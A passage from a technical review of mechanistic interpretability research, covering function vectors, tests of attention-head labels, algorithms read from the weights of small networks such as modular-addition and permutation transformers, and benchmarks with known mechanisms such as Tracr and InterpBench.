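They found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were largest for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that behaves like an induction head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket.

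The directions along which activations vary most are not necessarily the ones difficult cases depend on. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network. Keeping two main directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. These models are small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

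### Function vectors

Function vectors, which the comparison with induction heads introduced, are the best evidence that a state from one prompt can trigger a task in another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the outputs of selected heads over prompts that give several examples of a task, then added the averages together:

v_task = Σ_h (average output of head h on prompts for the task)

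The researchers built the vector from ten heads in GPT-J. Adding it at the final token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the model, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only words that the model had handled correctly after ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

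The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. This is stronger evidence for a label than an ablation, because the sentence contains no request for an opposite.

A function vector might just raise the scores of likely answers, such as all plural nouns. To check, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favour the same 100 vocabulary tokens. For antonyms, the substitute reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the real vector. They also tried to build new tasks by addition:

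capital of last country = copy last item + capital of first country − copy first item

The model answered correctly 60% of the time with the resulting vector, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples. The same sum for antonyms reached only 7%, so combining vectors this way works for only some tasks.

Later studies disagree about how well the vectors work on new prompts, largely because they changed different aspects of the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks in six models, using a related vector, the difference between average activations with and without examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors scored 73.8% on the phrasing they came from and 74.4% on others, such as "antonym(X) =" instead of "The opposite of X is". Scores for English-to-Spanish vectors fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. However, every phrasing names the task, so the vector only had to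 strengthen a request already in the prompt.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* varied the format and language of the examples used to build each vector. Its test prompts mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with a word such as "salty". In Llama-3.1-70B, a vector from English antonym pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French pairs raised "su" and "dou", which begin French words for "sweet". A vector from multiple-choice questions raised an opening bracket by 53 points. The label "antonym" is therefore too broad for these vectors, which also carry the format of their examples.

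Vectors from heads chosen because they encode a concept consistently raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, but they could not start the task in a prompt without examples. Function vectors may not work in every model either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that its function vectors had not yet triggered tasks in Gemma 3 models when the prompt had no examples.

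*Function Induction and Task Generalization* tested a narrower label on a wider range of tasks. Its prompts contained sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and Gemma-2-9B learned to continue 3+3 with 7. Replacing the outputs of six heads with their outputs on ordinary sums lowered accuracy on the altered task from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to adding normally. If these heads supply "+1", their outputs should also raise the answer by one when the prompt contains no addition. After "2=2" and "3=", adding the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones did shift the model's scores towards 4.

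The same six heads mattered when the model had to shift letters in a cipher or the answers to multiple-choice questions, although it kept some accuracy without them. They also help explain mistakes in base-8 addition. For example, 13+35 is 48 in base ten but 50 in base eight, so both digits need adjusting. On sums like this, the model failed to adjust both digits 84% of the time. Without the six heads, it never adjusted either digit, which suggests that the heads supply the shift but that the model can't reliably determine when to apply it.

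### Four tests of attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether the usual evidence for a head's label also predicts transfer. The study used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. It separates four tests:

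1. Necessity: zeroing the head damages performance on one family more than on the others.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can read the family or the requested operation from the head's output.
3. Repair: restoring the head's normal output in the same prompt undoes the damage from zeroing it.
4. Transfer: moving the head's output into a prompt that requests another operation makes the model favour the answer to the original operation.

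Factual questions made a sixth family, giving 18 combinations of model and family. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads that clearly passed the necessity test. Classifiers identified the family from these sets with 76–93% accuracy. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so classifier accuracy doesn't help identify the heads that matter.

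The clock questions in Qwen show how the fourth test can overturn an interpretation that the first three support. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 in any other family. Restoring the normal output of the leading head, 0.0, in the second half of the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage from zeroing it. Restoring its output at the answer positions repaired only 0.06, so the head matters while the model processes the question.

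If head 0.0 carries the requested operation, then replacing its activations on "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" with those from "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" should move the model's answer from 2:00 towards 8:00. Quirke made swaps of this kind with head 0.0 alone, at all prompt positions. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. Without a control, this would look like a successful transfer of addition.

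In the control, the source prompt requests the same operation as the target and differs only in surface details. No change of operation could therefore favour the source answer, yet its log-probability rose by 1.338. The log-probability of impossible answers rose too. The head was evidently carrying general context from the source prompt rather than an instruction to add. Moving all five heads gave the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 compared with 1.600 in the control.

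Other controls use a source prompt with the same answer but a different operation, which tests whether the patch only transfers the answer. Another control patches a prompt with its own activations, which should change nothing. Quirke also required the model's top answer to change, since a small rise in probability shows that the patch had some influence but not that it switched the operation.

Among the cases Quirke presents as representative, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth. Some had almost no effect. For example, restoring Mistral's head 25.12 on date questions repaired all the damage from zeroing it, but moving its output changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. Others had a negative effect or, like the clock head, changed the controls just as much.

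Transfer doesn't require decodability either. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf found a vector that made the model name capital cities with 88% accuracy. Without the vector, projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary put the right capital among the top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time in any layer. A more flexible classifier recovered the answer in five of ten such cases. Nadaf tried to decode the answer, whereas Quirke tried to decode the family or operation, so the two results are not exact opposites.

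Quirke's transfer results include the full set of controls for only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Each family has only 25 questions, and the results for attention heads lack complete confidence intervals. The main tests also leave out MLP layers and directions in the residual stream, either of which could hold the operation.

### Whether failed transfer refutes a label

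A head's label may be correct even if its output fails to control the answer to a prompt with a different request. After the swap, the clock question still contains the word "before", and the other heads still process it. This contradictory mix of activations may never have occurred in training, so the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

One of Quirke's own checks supports this objection. A function vector for comparing numbers raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% on prompts that didn't specify the task. On prompts with explicit instructions to make the opposite comparison, the same vector left the success rate at zero. So a state that can trigger a task failed to do so under conditions like those in which Quirke tested the heads.

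An intervention can, in principle, override an explicit request. Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract, and in one of three training runs the model stored the operation in a compact form that an intervention could switch. The intervention produced the other operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random change of the same size. But the intervention changed the residual stream of a tiny model, and Quirke doesn't treat the result as proof that the method would detect a similar state in the heads of a large one.

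The objection is most convincing for heads whose transfer had no effect, since the rest of the network could have outweighed them. It is less convincing for the clock head, 0.0, because that swap did change the output, and a weak intervention can't explain why the control changed it more. The operation could still be stored elsewhere or spread over several components, but these results are no reason to say that this head carries it. They don't undermine the more modest claim that the head is needed to process clock questions.

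Unnatural interventions can also produce false successes. On sentences that repeat both names, ablation made the indirect object circuit look better than the full model. Altered prompts avoid this problem because the network produces every activation itself, but they test an account of the whole behaviour rather than the label of a single head. The new sentences alone refuted the published algorithm, but Nainani and colleagues needed path patching to show that the model still relied on the same heads.

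## Reading the algorithm from the weights

Swapping activations and altering prompts tests a network on a sample of inputs. The weights determine what the network does on every input, so an algorithm read from them would also cover untested inputs. The copy suppression study read parts of a single head in GPT-2 small this way. Most such accounts of whole networks are of very small ones that researchers trained on a single mathematical operation.

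### Modular addition

In modular addition with a modulus of 113, sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to do this, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network soon memorised those pairs, but it learned to add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delay grokking.

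According to Nanda and colleagues, the finished network adds a and b in four steps:

1. The embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)).
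4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies, and the sum is the logit of c.

Step 3 relies on this identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so the network can store them as weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

This is easy to check by hand with a modulus of 7, where the right answer to 5 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the last, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their sum, minus a full turn, is 102.9°, the angle for 2. For the wrong answer 3, the identity gives a score of (−0.223 × −0.901) + (0.975 × 0.434) = 0.62. The table shows the score of every answer at each frequency.

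| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single circle gives fairly high scores to the neighbours of the right answer. Adding the scores from all the circles removes this problem, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is far from it on another.

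The weights of the real network fit this description closely. The embedding uses six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those six. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto the ten directions, the results closely matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained over 90% of the variance in each projection.

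They also ablated frequencies in the logits. Performance fell when they removed any of the five, but not when they removed any other frequency. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise or left over from memorisation.

This account also explained the delay in learning. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and found that the algorithm formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs remained low. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

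### How the network multiplies

Step 2 is the weakest part of the account. The trigonometric identities for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) multiply a value for a by a value for b, but a layer of simple neurons adds its inputs. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a network can avoid this multiplication. They named the original algorithm the clock and their alternative the pizza.

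The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies towards 9, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, so the line identifies the sum. To treat the two sides of the line alike, the network needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can calculate. The resulting logit has one more factor than the clock's:

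pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor makes the network less certain when the numbers are far apart on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

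Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer with a modulus of 59. In one, attention was fixed and gave equal weight to both numbers. For single circles in that network, the pizza formula, in which the logits depend on the distance between a and b, explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The other kind had ordinary attention, and its logits showed no such dependence. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design lead to different algorithms. They also found that many networks used no circles, and that only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings.

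In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion. They examined the inputs to the neurons in the example networks that Zhong and colleagues published. The clock network's neurons received the sum of the two points on the circle, just as in the pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable by this measure. They write that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Their evidence is more direct than a comparison of logits, because the two algorithms differ in what attention passes to the neurons.

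How, then, does adding two points produce the cosine of a sum? He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, answer this for simple networks without attention. Each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave of one frequency, shifted by an angle φ. Its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency, shifted by 2φ. Within each frequency, the neurons' shifts are spread evenly around the circle. If the neurons square their inputs, the average over all shifts is:

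average of (cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² · cos(wc + 2φ) = cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

No single neuron calculates the right-hand side. Each gives a noisy signal, and the noise cancels across neurons. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The extra factor is the square of the factor in the pizza algorithm.

This method has a side effect, because multiplying out the right-hand side gives:

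½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

The last two terms wrongly raise the scores of the answers 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7 and all three frequencies, the right answer still scores highest, at 1.25. The answers 3 and 1 (twice 5 and twice 4, modulo 7) score about 0.38, and all others score −0.5. The trained networks use a nonlinearity other than squaring, so this formula describes them only approximately.

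*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks at a more abstract level. By the Chinese remainder theorem, remainders for smaller moduli can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a set of nearby candidates on its circle, and the answer is where these sets overlap. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed in several kinds of network. Their description is general because it doesn't specify how a neuron identifies its set of candidates, which is where the clock and pizza differ.

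Even a well-supported account of small networks may not apply to language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about weekdays and months.

### Multiplying permutations

Researchers reached two conflicting explanations of how a network solves a related task. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and one shuffle followed by another is equivalent to a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and must output the combined shuffle. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses this task and describes it as completing a multiplication table. In that paper, the network trains on 40% of the table's 14,400 entries and must predict the rest.

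Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. In mathematics, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. For inputs a and b, the network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them to get ρ(ab), and score each answer c by:

logit of c = trace(ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹))

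Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case of this one.

Their evidence came from every stage of the network:

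- The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used 17. Sixteen correspond to the entries of a 4 × 4 representation, and one records whether a shuffle is even or odd (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps).
- The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
- Removing the part of the neurons' activations that corresponds to the 4 × 4 matrix for ab raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. Removing the parts for a or b alone had no effect.

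Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplies matrices, except for the single number that records even or odd. They proposed that it tracks where individual cards go. Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined shuffle moves a card from place 5 to place 1. This happens only if the place where the first shuffle puts that card is the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 1. The neuron therefore assigns a number to each possible place:

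| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the card from 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves the card from here to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers add up to 0 if the places match, and to some other total if the card went elsewhere. An ordinary neuron also outputs 0 for negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting place and destination are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

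The shuffles that move a card from one given place to another form one kind of coset, and other neurons use other kinds. In 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six, over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all shuffles, usually by a very large factor. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

Stander and colleagues' account also predicts the results of interventions they made on the network. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, because matching places no longer cancelled, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both. They then replaced the neurons' nonlinearity with the absolute value, so that every non-zero total would produce a signal. This lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account does not predict.

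The logits fit both accounts, although they had seemed to support matrix multiplication. The trace of a shuffle's matrix in the 4 × 4 representation is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus one. The trace for ab followed by c⁻¹ is therefore the number of cards that ab and c move to the same place, minus one. A network that counts these cards produces the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices. The ablations by Chughtai and colleagues don't distinguish the two accounts either, because the directions they removed also carry the information about cosets.

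According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which uses the dispute to argue for systematic audits, a third study found both explanations partly correct. That study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), describes a structure called a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that each matrix of a representation only rearranges among themselves. In the card example, the set has five vectors, one for each place, and the matrix for a shuffle sends the vector for each card's old place to the vector for its new place.

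Each neuron measures its two inputs using vectors from such a set. Chughtai and colleagues are therefore right that the network uses representations, although no neuron has to calculate a whole matrix product. These measurements also explain the cosets, because a measurement on a finite set of vectors can take only a few values, and all shuffles in the same coset give the same value.

### Compact proofs

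Wu and colleagues tested their account with a compact proof, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method proves a minimum for a network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation of how the network works can reduce the computation by showing that many inputs don't need separate checks. Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to check the resulting proof and how close the proven minimum is to the true accuracy.

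The networks find the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. If the weights show that an attention head always attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to, a simplified proof could check each pair of largest and next-largest numbers, at most 4,096 in all. For each pair, it would check that the network gives the right answer even if the other numbers interfere as much as possible.

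Using an explanation to prove a bound on a model's performance is a stricter test than causal scrubbing, which can let errors cancel out. The proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. It fails if it relies on a false claim about the weights, and vague claims don't help shorten it. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

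The method's strictness is also its main drawback. Trained weights contain small irregularities that serve no apparent purpose. Their effects largely cancel in practice, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, and the worst-case error grows as it passes from one matrix to the next. The proven minimum accuracy can therefore be close to zero for a network that is almost always right. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of unstructured error as a central obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models.

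For the shuffling task, the proof based on ρ-sets took a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not prove any useful minimum accuracy using only the earlier explanations. This is a clear advantage for the combined account, but it does not show whether the other 55% of networks work differently or just have noisier weights.

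### Sparse weights

Ordinary language models have too many connections to trace by hand, but the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code have few enough to trace for simple tasks. One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP layer has one neuron that responds to any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

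Here the labels describe both what the components respond to and how they are connected, so a reader can follow the calculation from input to output. But the explanation covers a single narrow behaviour of a model built to be readable. Such models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have begun to link sparse models to ordinary models that people already use, which could make the method useful for those models too, but the results are preliminary.

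### Parameter decomposition

Another approach takes an ordinary trained model and splits its weight matrices into simpler parts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, approximate the output y of a matrix for an input x as:

y ≈ Σ_c g_c · (v_c · x) · u_c

Each part c reads the input along the direction v_c and writes along the direction u_c. The gate g_c is 1 when the part is active and 0 otherwise. A matrix can be split in many ways, so Cao and colleagues train the gates to correspond to features of the model's activations, as in a sparse autoencoder. The gates are therefore an addition to the model and cannot be read from its weights alone.

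They tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model five pieces of text, four on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 57% of the time for Qwen-3-8B, against 20% for guessing. The method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed on a four-layer model, scored 22%.

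Removing selected parts of the Qwen matrix affected a chosen feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts, but the change in the chosen feature was still only about 5% as large as the change in the other features.

Cao and colleagues then split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and examined the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified for the indirect object task. In induction head 5.5, they found a query part active on names and a key part active on tokens following names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. Head 5.5 and duplicate token head 3.0 feed into S-inhibition head 8.6, which has parts that respond more strongly to names that have already appeared.

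This helps explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", a question Wang and colleagues left open. A key part in head 8.6 reads the signals from the two earlier heads, which mark that name as a repeat. When Cao and colleagues removed this part and a matching query part, the head's attention to the second "John" fell sharply. The evidence for the connections between heads is less direct. The researchers looked for connections using a score that is high when one part writes along a direction that another reads and both are active on the same text. They then checked selected connections with approximate patching and other tests.

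The decomposition contains 442,368 parts, compared with the 26 heads in the original circuit, and a person still has to interpret them to find the relevant ones. Some parts are also too general. Head 5.5 has a part for "token following a name", but the task depends on the token after "John". The descriptions of head 8.6 concern repeated names, although the position of the first mention matters more. How the network encodes that position remains unclear, even with the weights split this finely.

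## Tests on systems whose mechanism is already known

When a system was designed by people, researchers know which parts produce a behaviour and what each part computes, so they can check whether a method has explained the behaviour or only located it. They have no such answer to check against for how GPT-2 small encodes the position of a repeated name, so they can judge an account of it only by indirect evidence.

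### A processor running video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to a unit that adds them. That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods would lead to a description like this, and applied them to a simulation of its 3,510 transistors as the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

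One experiment, similar to ablation, disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then tested whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. The games are programs in memory, and the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use. If only one game needs a certain function before its first frame, the transistors behind that function will seem specific to that game. Someone who didn't know the chip might therefore call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". That label would be wrong, although the experiment correctly shows that the game fails without the transistor. Jonas and Kording expect that such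 findings would not generalise to other games.

Other methods also found real patterns that explained little. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of them had a direct role in setting that brightness. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns picked up the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these signals don't show how the chip executes an instruction.

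Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would reveal more if the experimenter also controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Researchers choose contrasting prompts for the same purpose in activation patching.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called comparing the chip with the brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, contain many redundant circuits, rewire themselves as they learn and have no software separate from their hardware. Jonas and Kording agree that results from a chip may not carry over to brains, but reply that the chip should be the easier case because it is deterministic, has one type of transistor and allows any experiment.

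Some of these objections are weaker for a language model, because its weights stay fixed while it runs and researchers can record and change every activation. But a language model does contain redundancy. Its weights also hold both the program and the machinery that runs it, so a head could specialise in one task, whereas a transistor in the chip could not be specific to Donkey Kong. The chip study shows that damage to a single behaviour is poor evidence for a functional label, but not that such labels are always wrong.

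### A program compiled into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, to get transformers whose algorithms are known in advance. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that gathers information from selected positions becomes an attention head. The compiler determines which values each variable can take and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. It then builds a block for every operation, arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the weight matrices.

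This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "x a c x", the compiled network computes:

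| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention weight on each position so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. An MLP layer carries out the first line of the program, and a single attention head carries out the other two lines. The head's QK matrix selects the positions, and its OV matrix copies is_x into the output dimension.

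A perfect method for finding circuits would return this MLP layer and this head, but not the program they run. A second network would give the same answer on every input if its MLP layer marked every token except "x" and its head wrote one minus the average. At position 3 the marks would be 0, 1 and 1, so the head would write 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, as before. Both networks have the same working components, and patching in either component's output from another input has the same effect in both. We therefore can't tell from a list of components whether the MLP layer detects "x" or everything else.

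Compiled weights differ from trained ones because most of them are zero and no two variables share a dimension. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" counter worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A sorting program also remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, even though the training penalised differences at every layer. The compiled version had used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed one seemed to record the position as a quantity along a single dimension. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, so the researchers no longer knew the network's exact mechanism.

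### A circuit trained into a network

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, started with new transformers and trained them to behave like compiled ones. Their collection has 86 small models. Tracr programs supplied the circuits for 85 of them, and the last contains a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. The training has three goals:

1. Without any intervention, the network gives the right answer.
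2. Under interchange interventions on the circuit's components, the network's output agrees with the compiled model's.
3. After a swap of activations in a component outside the circuit, the answer stays the same.

An earlier training method had only the first two goals. Components outside the intended circuit performed part of the computation because the method did not penalise this. With the third goal added, the 16 main models passed both swap tests every time on held-out inputs. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are also distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

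Zero ablation gave a less reassuring result, since removing components outside the circuit changed the output. Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

### How well discovery methods find the planted parts

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Edge attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which is faster but less exact. A refined version uses gradients at several points between two inputs. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off the parts the task doesn't need. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks a true connection above a false one.

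ACDC did better than subnetwork probing applied to components, and a randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. ACDC did not differ significantly from the refined version of attribution patching, while the basic version did poorly. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, showed no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Testing on known circuits therefore revealed a difference between these two methods, but planting the circuits may have created part of it. Gradients in these models are very small, possibly because training continued until every swap test was perfect, and small gradients would put methods that depend on them at a disadvantage.

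In an ordinary model, researchers don't know the true circuit, so they usually choose between candidates by faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in pretrained language models. They made alternatives of equal size by swapping some of a known circuit's parts for others. They ranked the circuits by faithfulness, measured by how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. They also ranked them by the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model when everything outside the circuit is resampled.

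When both rankings used resampling, they conflicted for 0.7% to 16.3% of the pairs of alternatives, depending on the InterpBench model. When faithfulness used zero ablation, the share of conflicting pairs reached 70% in two models. In one of these models, the circuit that matched fewer of the model's answers ranked higher in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an alternative. In those cases, it matched an average of 61 percentage points fewer answers than the other circuit.

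Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the circuit's own components. A worse circuit may happen to perform better with the changed inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 errors they selected for this test. The resampling figures are a fairer test than the zero-ablation figures, which probably exaggerate the problem because they partly measure a disagreement between two kinds of ablation.

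### Scoring the description

Gupta and colleagues state that InterpBench is not suitable for judging descriptions in words. *FIND* (2023) scores such descriptions, but the functions described are black boxes that an interpreter can only query with inputs. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They traced 163 components in 84 InterpBench models back to the program variables these components implement, and wrote a reference description for each component.

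Khan and colleagues give a language model agent the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. The agent inspects each component's activations, proposes a function and tests the proposal with code, in up to three rounds. It then assigns the component to one of five broad categories, describes what the component does, and states the task of the whole circuit. Two language models grade each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower grade counts. Newer versions have since replaced the models Khan and colleagues tested.

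| Agent | Categories right | Average description grade | Tasks identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
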